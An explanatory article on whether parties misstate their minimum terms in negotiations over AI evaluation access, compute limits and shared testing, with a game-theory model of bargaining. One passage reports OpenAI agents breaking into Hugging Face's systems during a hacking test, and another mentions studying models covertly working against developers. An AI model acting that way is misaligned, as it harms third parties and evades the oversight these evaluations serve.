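# Misrepresenting bargaining positions in multilateral AI negotiations

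## Minimum terms and what counts as misstating them

Governments, AI developers and outside testers bargain over who may examine advanced AI models, how much computing power may go into them, and which test results governments share with one another. Each party has a limit beyond which it would rather have no agreement, and it knows that limit better than anyone else does. It can therefore claim that its limit is stricter than it is, hoping for better terms. Economists, game theorists and ethicists have studied such claims for decades, mostly in commerce and in crises between states.

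### The parties and their minimum terms

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate *evaluation access* with outside testers, including nonprofits such as METR, commercial firms, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. These talks settle a tester's access to models, checkpoints (versions saved during training), data, and staff, and its right to publish. Some testers are *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Six METR staff do this at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026). Much of the friction is over the final report, because developers fear for their trade secrets and testers want to publish what they find, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described.

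*Shared testing* means tests that several governments or institutes run jointly, or whose results they exchange. The parties are mostly governments, whose institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network produced the joint guidance in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Its members work together on technical questions, but their interests are not identical. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced that its AI testing centre would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network, and the UK AI Security Institute, in notes on a discussion about evaluation, left open what evaluators should share. A *compute limit* is an agreed ceiling on the chips or the computation used to train or run AI models. Governments would be the main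 parties to one, with developers putting pressure on them.

A party's *minimum terms* are the worst deal it would accept rather than have no deal. Economists call this the reservation value, or in a sale the reservation price. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* (Strudler, 2023) defines the reservation price as the worst price one is willing to accept. For a tester, the minimum terms are the least access that still makes the test worth running. For a developer, they are the most access it will allow, so its "minimum" can be a maximum number of weeks. A government in compute talks would have a lowest ceiling it could accept for its own industry and a highest ceiling it could accept for a rival's.

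A party's minimum terms are the least it would accept, which may differ from what it thinks right. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government paper, lists what evaluators should disclose "at minimum". A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Both are proposed standards. A signatory of the letter might refuse a contract that breaks the standard or might sign it reluctantly, and nobody can tell which from the letter alone.

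Suppose a government institute wants to test a model before its release. Its staff need at least 3 weeks to finish the tests that matter, and with less time the institute would rather decline than put its name to the result. The developer would accept a delay of up to 6 weeks. Each side's *outside option* is what it gets if the talks fail. The institute could test the model after release, through the same interface as any customer, and the developer could release the model without the institute's test and take the criticism. Each side's minimum terms depend on its outside option. If a new law barred release without a government test, the developer would accept a delay of more than 6 weeks, even if its engineering and weekly costs stayed the same.

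The *bargaining zone* is the set of deals that meets every party's true minimum terms, here anything from 3 to 6 weeks. Neither side can see it. The institute's 3 and the developer's 6 are *private information*, which one party knows and the others can only estimate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list the usual objects of such uncertainty: how much the others value a possible agreement, what their outside options are, and what they themselves believe about everyone else. (Their subject is bargaining between AI agents, but the analysis comes from the economics of human bargaining.)

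Now the institute says it needs at least 5 weeks and the developer says it can give at most 4. Each figure is a *stated minimum*, meaning what a party says its minimum terms are, whether or not that is true. These positions don't overlap, so the zone looks empty, although both sides would prefer 3, 4, 5 or 6 weeks to failure. In general, if the institute's true minimum is *a* weeks, the developer's true limit is *b* weeks, and they overstate their strictness by *x* and *y* weeks, the stated positions overlap only when *x* + *y* is no larger than *b* − *a*. In the example, the overstatements add up to 4 weeks and the zone is only 3 weeks wide. Overstating is attractive because if only the institute had done it, the stated positions would have overlapped at 5 to 6 weeks, the end of the zone it prefers.

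### When a stated minimum is a misrepresentation

*Misrepresentation* is stating minimum terms that the speaker knows to be stricter than the true ones, in order to get a better deal. Three conditions have to hold together:

- the speaker presented the term as a minimum;
- the speaker knew that it was not;
- the aim was a better deal.

The institute's demand for "at least 5" weeks misstates its minimum terms if its director knew that 3 weeks would do and wanted the extra time. If she named an impossible figure because her government wanted the talks to collapse, that would be sabotage instead, and a better offer would not lead to an agreement.

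Several common bargaining moves resemble misrepresentation but fall outside the definition. An institute that opens with "we would like 8 weeks" has made a high demand without claiming that 8 is its minimum. One that declines to name a figure has only withheld information. A developer that truthfully says it has never given anyone more than 4 weeks may leave a false impression about what it would accept. Ethicists call this paltering. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, distinguishes paltering and misleading omissions from active lying, but concedes that paltering can do as much damage. A sincere threat is not misrepresentation either. An institute that says it will walk away below 5 weeks, and means it, is telling the truth about what it will do, even if 4 weeks would serve it better than no deal.

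False statements of fact need more care because they often accompany false minimums. Sherwood tells of a salesman, Zach, who has a new packaging machine, no enquiries from customers, and a boss who wants it placed at almost any price. Zach tells a buyer that other customers are interested and that his boss will not permit a discount. An hour later they agree on 20 per cent off. The claim about other customers is a false statement of fact, which somebody with access to the firm's correspondence could check. The claim about the discount misrepresents the firm's minimum terms. In AI talks, the equivalent of the first claim would be a developer's false figure for what each week of delay costs, or a false account of what its model can do. *Claim verification* is checking the facts that a party gives as the reason for its stated minimum. *Compliance verification* is checking that a party does what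 it agreed to do. It would detect a related form of deception, the promise made in bad faith. A developer that signs for 6 weeks and intends to cut the tester off after 2 has deceived its partner about its future conduct, whatever it said about its minimum.

A sincere change of mind is not a misstatement. A director who believed on Monday that her staff needed 5 weeks, and learned on Thursday that they could manage in 3, did not misstate anything on Monday.

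The definition is harder to apply when the party is an organisation. Suppose a government would accept 3 weeks but tells its negotiator that its minimum is 5. If she repeats this in good faith, she is not lying, but her government is misrepresenting its minimum terms through her, because the people who set the position know it is false and want a better deal. A negotiator's evident honesty is therefore weak evidence about her government's position, since a government that expects the other side to look for signs of lying has a reason to send someone who doesn't know the true figure.

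A delegate's claim that her legislature would never ratify the deal is also hard to classify. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described her situation as a two-level game. She bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with her own legislature, agencies and interest groups at another, and a deal must be acceptable at both. A narrow range of ratifiable deals at home can strengthen her position abroad, so she has a reason to describe that range as narrower than it is. If she believes that the legislature would refuse, its limit is her country's true minimum and she has reported it. If she knows that it would consent, she has misrepresented the minimum. Presumably she often has no firm idea and says "never" because it is useful. She then does not *know* the stated minimum to be false, so the definition doesn't cover her claim, though she deserves little credit for making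 it. Zach made the same kind of claim when he said "My boss won't allow it", and a developer's negotiator can make it about a board.

Announcing a minimum can also make it real. The institute's director, who would have accepted 3 weeks, tells a parliamentary committee that she will never accept less than 5. She might now lose her job if she agreed to 4 weeks, so she would prefer no deal. Her statement was false when she made it, but became true because it was public. Whether it counts as misrepresentation depends on what she knew and intended when she spoke. If she meant the statement to bind her and understood that it would, she made a commitment rather than a misrepresentation.

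### An outward test

Anyone studying real negotiations cannot directly observe what a speaker knew or intended, and so needs a test based on observable behavior. The usable test is whether a party accepted less than its stated minimum when nothing relevant had changed since it stated that minimum.

The second half of the test excludes concessions explained by something other than a misstated minimum. Suppose the institute insists on 5 weeks and signs for 4. It may have won the right to publish without approval, and 4 weeks with that right may be worth more to it than 5 without. It may have received a *side payment*, a benefit outside the matter under negotiation, such as computing credits for another project. Its outside option may have worsened because the developer brought the release date forward. A new director may have arrived with different priorities. In each case, the institute's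 minimum terms changed or it got more from the deal than the 4 weeks, so the test should not count the concession.

When none of these explanations is apparent, the concession is evidence of misrepresentation but not proof. Outsiders may miss a relevant change because they lack the private information that made the stated minimum hard to check. The party may also have been mistaken about its own needs, which is common when staff have never tested a model of that kind, or it may have given in to pressure and signed something worse than no deal. How much a concession should move an observer depends on how often sincere parties make them too. If, for illustration, half of all stated minimums were false, and unexplained concessions followed 60 per cent of the false ones and 20 per cent of the sincere ones, such a concession would raise the probability of misrepresentation from one half to three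 quarters.

The test also misses bluffs that succeed or destroy a deal, though it catches those the other side calls. If the institute says its minimum is 5, holds out, and gets 5, it never accepts less than its stated minimum, and nobody learns that it would have accepted 3. If both sides overstate their minimums and the talks collapse, there is no acceptance to observe.

### Whether such statements are lies

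Misrepresenting one's minimum terms is usually a lie by ordinary definitions, and the dispute is over whether negotiation excuses it. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, grants that a house seller lies on the standard definitions if she says $90,000 is the lowest price she will accept while knowing that she would take $80,000. The seller also meets Sherwood's definition, which requires that the speaker assert something she believes to be false, with the intent to deceive and disadvantage another.

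Albert Carr gave the best-known defence of business bluffing in a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* essay. In a passage that appears in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he wrote that most bluffing in business should be regarded "simply as game strategy", like bluffing in poker, and does not reflect on the bluffer's morals. According to the extract on the website Vested, he included conscious misstatement, concealment of pertinent facts and exaggeration, and counted government officials among the people executives might have to deceive. The College of Charleston's outline of the essay separates his empirical claim, that firms which refuse to bluff put themselves at a serious disadvantage, from his moral claim that bluffing is legitimate. One can accept the first claim without the second, which many critics have rejected. Koehn (1997), in *Business and Game-Playing*, calls the comparison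 with games a false analogy.

Sherwood rejects the idea that negotiators tacitly consent to being lied to, which he thinks underlies the poker comparison. He argues that tacit consent should still hold when made explicit. In Strudler's example, a diner who orders from a menu tacitly agrees to pay, and could just as well sign a form saying so. But if two negotiators openly agreed that either might lie, their statements would lose almost all meaning. Strudler replies that people can coherently consent to some lies among many statements without knowing which statements are lies, as players of certain parlour games do. He concedes, however, that there is no reason to think negotiators actually consent.

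Strudler's own defence rests on assumption of risk. Suppose a puritan joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. He hasn't consented to being bluffed, but he has no complaint if somebody does it, because he knows the game, joins it freely, and can't fairly make the others change it for him. Strudler thinks the same holds for reservation prices between experienced negotiators. Both sides would gain from exchanging some information, but a side that is candid alone risks exploitation, and bluffing lets them reveal the truth gradually. If the institute and the developer each know that the other pads its figure by about 2 weeks, they can read "at least 5" as 3 and "at most 4" as 6.

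Bluffs may not carry that much information. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?*, a short teaching text, argues that weak states' talk conveys nothing meaningful because they always have a reason to bluff. Such talk is *cheap talk*, which carries no penalty and binds nobody. Strudler's main example does little to support his view. A taxi driver in Madrid told him that his ten boxes were far too many to carry, meaning to open a negotiation over a high fare. Strudler took him at his word, paid what was on the meter and rented a car, so the driver lost a job that both men wanted him to do.

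Strudler's defence also excludes lies to naive counterparts and lies about what is being sold, and he allows that lying may corrode a relationship in which the parties have established trust. In *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, Dees and Cramton (1991) make the related argument that the duty to be honest about one's settlement preferences rests on trust that others will follow the same rule, and weakens where grounds for that trust are missing. Both arguments offer a weaker defence of bluffing in AI talks than in car sales. Testers and developers expect to deal with each other again, and when a bluff prevents a safety test, some of the risk falls on people who took no part in the talks and so never accepted it.

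### What the law covers

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1(a), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. Comment 2 to the rule, reproduced in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* and in Todd's column for the D.C. Bar, says that statements about "a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement of a claim" are ordinarily not statements of material fact, because negotiators by convention do not take them that way. The Texas version, in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020*, says they may be "merely" negotiating positions. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses that "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions and cites two opinions of the Association's ethics committee in support. The comment concerns the professional discipline of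 lawyers, so it does not establish that such statements are honest, and it does not regulate diplomats or a company's head of policy.

Richard Shell's 1991 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?*, reports that American law recognises no general duty of good faith in negotiating a commercial agreement. Fraud law still applies, and a developer faces more legal risk from false statements of fact than from misstating its minimum terms, as with a false "at most 4 weeks".

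The nearest provision for negotiations between governments is Article 49 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under it, a state "induced to conclude a treaty by the fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State" may invoke the fraud as invalidating its consent. The article does not define fraudulent conduct or mention minimum terms. The Convention applies to treaties between states, so it does not cover an access agreement between an institute and a developer. Even for a treaty on compute limits, the remedy would poorly suit a government that gave up too much because it believed a false minimum. That government would still have signed only if it expected the treaty to be better than its outside option. Invoking fraud would let it withdraw its consent, but would not get it the better terms that the other side had been ready to accept.

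## Talks over access to AI models, September to November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers negotiated with outside testers over embedded evaluation, while Britain sought access to new American models that the US government wanted its own testers to see first. In both disputes, a party retreated from an earlier position. That alone doesn't meet the outward test, which requires that the party had stated a minimum and that nothing relevant had changed since. Most of the positions in these talks were demands, pledges or proposed standards rather than stated minimums.

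### Terms agreed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI then invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, to study what the agents had done. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI chose the dates the study would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The study's scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

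The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report to the company had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. In their judgement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from cases the report points out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

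OpenAI had planned a two-day stay but gave the investigators six days over three visits. The second visit dealt with questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. On the third, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts because the investigators had pointed out gaps. The extra time was a concession of a kind, but it does not count under the outward test because nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI had called two days a limit. The gaps were also new information, which gave OpenAI a reason it did not have in July to allow more time.

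The episode also shows that METR would accept a broad right of redaction, at least in an urgent inquiry where it would probably have had no inside access otherwise. It could reasonably set stricter minimum terms for a long stay inside a company.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' letter

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Some days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", but that developers should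 still be able to protect sensitive information.

Researchers and evaluators answered on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and pay nothing that depends on what they find.
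- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work, speak directly to the board, and publish findings and evidence. The developer may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
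- Developers do not retaliate for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funds.
- Evaluators get the access of a highly privileged employee for the purposes of their evaluation, including the same systems and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter's conditions are a proposed standard. The signatories do not undertake to refuse work that falls short of it, although the title and the words "at least" make the conditions look like a stated minimum. They signed in a personal capacity, but a chief executive's signature is still reasonable evidence of what an organisation wants. Three leaders of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, signed: its chief executive Jacob Steinhardt, its chief scientist Sarah Schwettmann and its head of governance Conrad Stosz. Charles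 Foster of METR's policy staff and Samira Nedungadi, an engineering head at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, also signed, but a single employee's signature is little evidence of what the organisation wants.

Evaluators had little power to insist on the conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" in which no uniform rules entitled them to anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It included a promise to work with an independent outside evaluator but gave no details of how. The list of past work in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives some indication of what METR could do without a company's agreement. METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, but lists its assessments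 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. Without an agreement, it could still have tested those two companies' released products as a customer, but it would not have seen training data, unreleased models or internal records.

Money was a smaller constraint for METR. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could afford to turn a developer down, which should have made its minimum terms stricter than those of an evaluator that depended on fees.

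### Editorial control, 5 to 15 October

Two people told Reuters anonymously that on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. The proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one person said, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had evolved.

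Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, only the redaction of confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A negotiator might fairly call such a clause editorial control, since the developer has a large say in what is confidential, and the company might sincerely disagree.

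Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. The agreement does not let the company veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's six embedded people as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

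A private demand for strict editorial control on 5 October would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's public position of 12 September. If Anthropic's negotiators told METR in early October that the company could not sign without that control, the likely explanations are that its leaders had changed their minds, that the negotiators meant something narrower, such as consent over trade secrets, or that they overstated the minimum the company would accept. But the people who spoke to Reuters described only what the companies sought. They did not say that either company had threatened to walk away without it, or name the evaluators involved.

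The agreements Anthropic later signed give good support to its explanation that it offers different terms to different partners. Reuters reported that Anthropic is building three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio is in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic therefore kept its right to approve some evaluators' publications after letting METR publish without approval. Two people in talks with Anthropic in the same week could have accurately described opposite demands.

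A person familiar with the matter later told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. If that is right, fixed tiers cannot be the full explanation, because they would explain why partners got different offers but not why the offers improved.

Outside pressure could explain an improvement. The letter, the White House accord and a US Senate hearing on AI incidents all came before 5 October, and a company might take some days to respond to them. Reuters published its report on the dispute in the week of 12 October, too late to have caused a shift that had begun by the 8th, though reporters' questions before publication might have prompted it. METR's public proposal of 14 October, which asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions, also came too late to start the shift.

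New information about METR's reliability is a weaker explanation. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff had spent three weeks in the spring attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Anthropic can't have learned much more about METR in a few days in October, though it may have learned about contract terms, such as which redaction categories METR would accept.

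The final agreement also protected Anthropic's secrets in other ways. Even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the work of METR's embedded team, Clubic reported. Anthropic also withholds the architecture, because evaluators may work for other companies too. If Anthropic wanted editorial control mainly to stop leaks, these restrictions would have reduced its need for that control, and it could have given up the veto without going below its true minimum. The public record does not show when the parties settled the restrictions or whether Anthropic gave up the veto in exchange for them. Because of the restrictions, though, its concession does not count under the outward test as evidence that it overstated its minimum.

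METR continued its ordinary reviews after the agreement, publishing one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and another on automated research on 5 November. Both were about Anthropic's August risk report. None of the posts METR had listed by 5 November was presented as a report from the embedded team, so the promise of publication without a veto had not yet been tested by a finding that Anthropic disliked.

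### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's role. Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training.

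Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports with their own conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

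The agreement covers particular claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, and that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. If an employee outside the approved group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

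Critics said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff matters because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the terms did not meet the pledge. He noted that the announcement tied the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships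 over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

The criticism seems right that OpenAI gave less access than Altman promised. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would not have "employee-like access" in any ordinary sense. But promising more than it then gave is not evidence that OpenAI overstated its minimum terms. Altman may have made the promise in bad faith, never meaning to keep it, or OpenAI may still keep it later, since it says this first phase is a step towards fuller access. Two months is too short a time to tell which.

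According to the October report, OpenAI sought strict editorial control over publication. In November, Apollo got the right to publish independent conclusions. OpenAI said its position had not changed, since it had only ever wanted redactions. The November terms fit that account fairly well, because they restrict the evidence Apollo can publish but not its conclusions. They are also consistent with OpenAI having asked for more and settled for less. Without the drafts from early October, there is no stated minimum to compare the November terms with, which the outward test requires.

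### The signed terms against the letter

The table compares the letter's conditions with those in the two best documented agreements. The terms in the last column are Apollo's unless another evaluator is named.

| Matter | Letter, 18 September | Anthropic and METR, 15 October | OpenAI's agreements, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | Full control by the evaluator | No veto for Anthropic | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published for them |
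| Redaction | A time-limited process, for listed interests only | Narrow categories set beforehand; METR may dispute redactions in public | Confidential information, though not because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Payment and business ties | No ownership, no other significant business, no reward tied to findings | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | METR takes no payment for risk assessments; Goodfire sells technology to developers |
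| Access to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside closed categories | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Right to publish | Findings and evidence, after redaction | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, after redaction | Two reports; staff information only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

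METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to satisfying the letter but falls short most clearly on access to the models' architecture. The letter lets developers redact intellectual property from a publication, but its exceptions to access cover only the data of customers and other third parties. METR therefore accepted a restriction that the letter does not allow. This is hardly evidence that METR misstated anything, since METR had not signed the letter as an organisation and one policy employee had signed only for himself. METR's terms had improved a good deal since August, when OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the Hugging Face report.

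Of all the evaluators' moves in these months, Transluce's agreement with OpenAI looks most like accepting less than a stated minimum. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had signed the letter two months earlier. If Von Arx is right that no assessor can read Slack, Transluce has less access to internal systems than a senior employee doing similar work. It may also have no right to interview staff. Von Arx said two organisations have that right but did not name them.

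Even here, the resemblance depends on reading the letter as a threat to refuse. Steinhardt and his colleagues could have signed both documents sincerely if they thought a limited evaluation was better than none. The fifth condition, an employee's access "for the purposes of their evaluations", is also loosely worded. Someone checking a set of alignment tests for gaps might not need the company's chat messages.

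If Transluce had truly preferred no agreement to one without full access, it should have walked away on learning that OpenAI would offer no more. Learning OpenAI's limit during the talks therefore would not explain the shortfall, but a change in the deal's value to Transluce would. For example, Transluce might have concluded that a modest first phase would lead to better access later, as OpenAI suggested, or found that its particular task needed less access than embedded evaluation in general. No public information rules out either possibility.

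Evaluators' business ties depart more visibly from the letter, though mostly among evaluators that are not known to have endorsed it. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Tom's Guide noted that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The letter forbids payment only when it depends on findings, but it also bans other significant commercial dealings, and the joint business group is hard to reconcile with that ban.

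OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to reporting by The Information that IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, so one frontier developer part-owns an evaluator working inside another. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Because Goodfire sells its services to developers, it presumably never treated the letter's rule on business ties as its own minimum, so its agreement with OpenAI is not a concession on that point.

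### British access to new American models

The US and British governments disagreed about whose testers would see new models first. The US government asked developers to withhold new models until American testers had seen them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from Britain's AI Security Institute. British officials lobbied against this, and on 11 October the press reported a reversal.

On this account, Britain asked for access and obtained it. It did not accept less than it had demanded, so the outward test cannot be applied to it. Anthropic withheld the model at a government's request, which reveals little about the terms on which the company itself would have shared it. Even if Anthropic's staff told the institute that they could not hand the model over, they may have been reporting a real constraint set by someone else.

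Whether Washington retreated depends on how it worded the request. A request to wait until American testers have seen a model no longer applies once they have seen it. If they had finished with Mythos 5.1 by 11 October, the institute could have received it without any concession from Washington, and the timing of the lobbying would be partly a coincidence. If they had not, Washington gave up something it had asked for. Even then, the request may have been a preference rather than a stated minimum.

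The lobbying is direct evidence of outside pressure, but it could have changed the decision in several ways. British officials may have threatened to withdraw cooperation elsewhere, which would have worsened Washington's outside option. They may have given American officials new information, perhaps about work that the institute could do and American testers could not. Or they may have pointed out that the request, written with commercial releases or less friendly governments in mind, unintentionally covered a close partner. In that last case, Washington would have corrected a loosely worded demand after a complaint, without bluffing at any stage.

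American officials may also have overstated their minimum demands, describing the restriction as firm while privately expecting to exempt Britain in return for something. Outsiders would see the same sequence of request, refusal, lobbying and reversal in each of these cases. The date on which American testers finished with Mythos 5.1 would show whether the request had simply lapsed. An exemption for Britain alone would suggest different terms for different partners, while withdrawing the request for all allies would suggest that American officials had changed their minds about it.

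## Why negotiators overstate, and how this blocks deals between two parties

Outsiders can't tell whether any party to the 2026 talks overstated its minimum terms, but economists have worked out when overstating helps a negotiator and how often it prevents a deal. Most of their models describe a seller and a buyer haggling over a price. In the version below, the seller is a developer that could grant evaluation access, and the buyer is a government that can offer compensation, such as faster clearance of the developer's next model.

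### One round of sealed offers

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, proposed a model in which both parties submit sealed offers. Granting access costs the developer *c* and is worth *v* to the government, both measured in units of compensation. Each figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and each party knows only its own. The developer states how much compensation it asks for, and the government states how much it offers. If the offer is at least as high as the ask, they settle at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise the negotiation ends without a deal.

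The developer will accept no less than *c*, and the government will give no more than *v*. When *v* is larger than *c*, the bargaining zone is everything between them. Asking for more than *c* is only a high demand, but it has the same effect as overstating the minimum because the rules exclude any deal below the ask.

Suppose the developer's cost is 0.3 and it asks for slightly more. It gets half of the increase in every deal that still goes through. It loses only the deals in which the government would have offered barely more than 0.3, which would have gained it almost nothing. Some overstatement is therefore profitable whenever a deal is possible. A large overstatement is riskier because it also loses more valuable deals.

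The best amount depends on what the other side does. Liang, in *Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture notes, looks for an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that are each the best reply to the other, in which both parties follow straight-line rules. Suppose the government's offers range evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. If the developer asks *a*, the chance of a deal is (3/4 − *a*) × 3/2, and the average compensation in the deals that happen is 3*a*/4 + 3/16. The developer's expected gain is therefore

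(3*a*/4 + 3/16 − *c*) × (3/4 − *a*) × 3/2,

which is greatest at *a* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Asks of that form range evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. The same calculation for a government facing them gives a best offer of 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and those offers range from 1/12 to 3/4, as assumed at the start.

A developer with a cost of 0.3 does best by asking for 0.45. If it asked for its true cost, it would get a deal 67.5 per cent of the time, with an expected gain of 0.076. Asking for 0.45 cuts the chance of a deal to 45 per cent but raises the expected gain by a third, to 0.101. If the government were honest and always offered its full *v*, the developer would do best to overstate its cost even more, by asking for 0.53.

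The overstatement is largest for developers that could grant access most cheaply. It is 0.25 at a cost of zero and falls to zero at a cost of 0.75, where the developer has no chance of a deal. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) write in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that misrepresentation grows with the probability of trade.

If the government values access at 0.5, it offers 0.417. The developer, whose cost is 0.3, asks for 0.45, so they don't agree and miss out on a gain of 0.2 that they could have shared. If the government values access at 0.7, it offers 0.55 and they settle at 0.5, which leaves each of them 0.2 better off. In general, they reach a deal only when the government's value *v* exceeds the developer's cost *c* by at least 1/4.

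A deal would benefit both sides in half of all possible pairs of *c* and *v*, but the parties reach a deal in only 9/32 of all pairs. The deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties still realise 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84 per cent. Laboratory tests can measure how closely real people follow these strategies.

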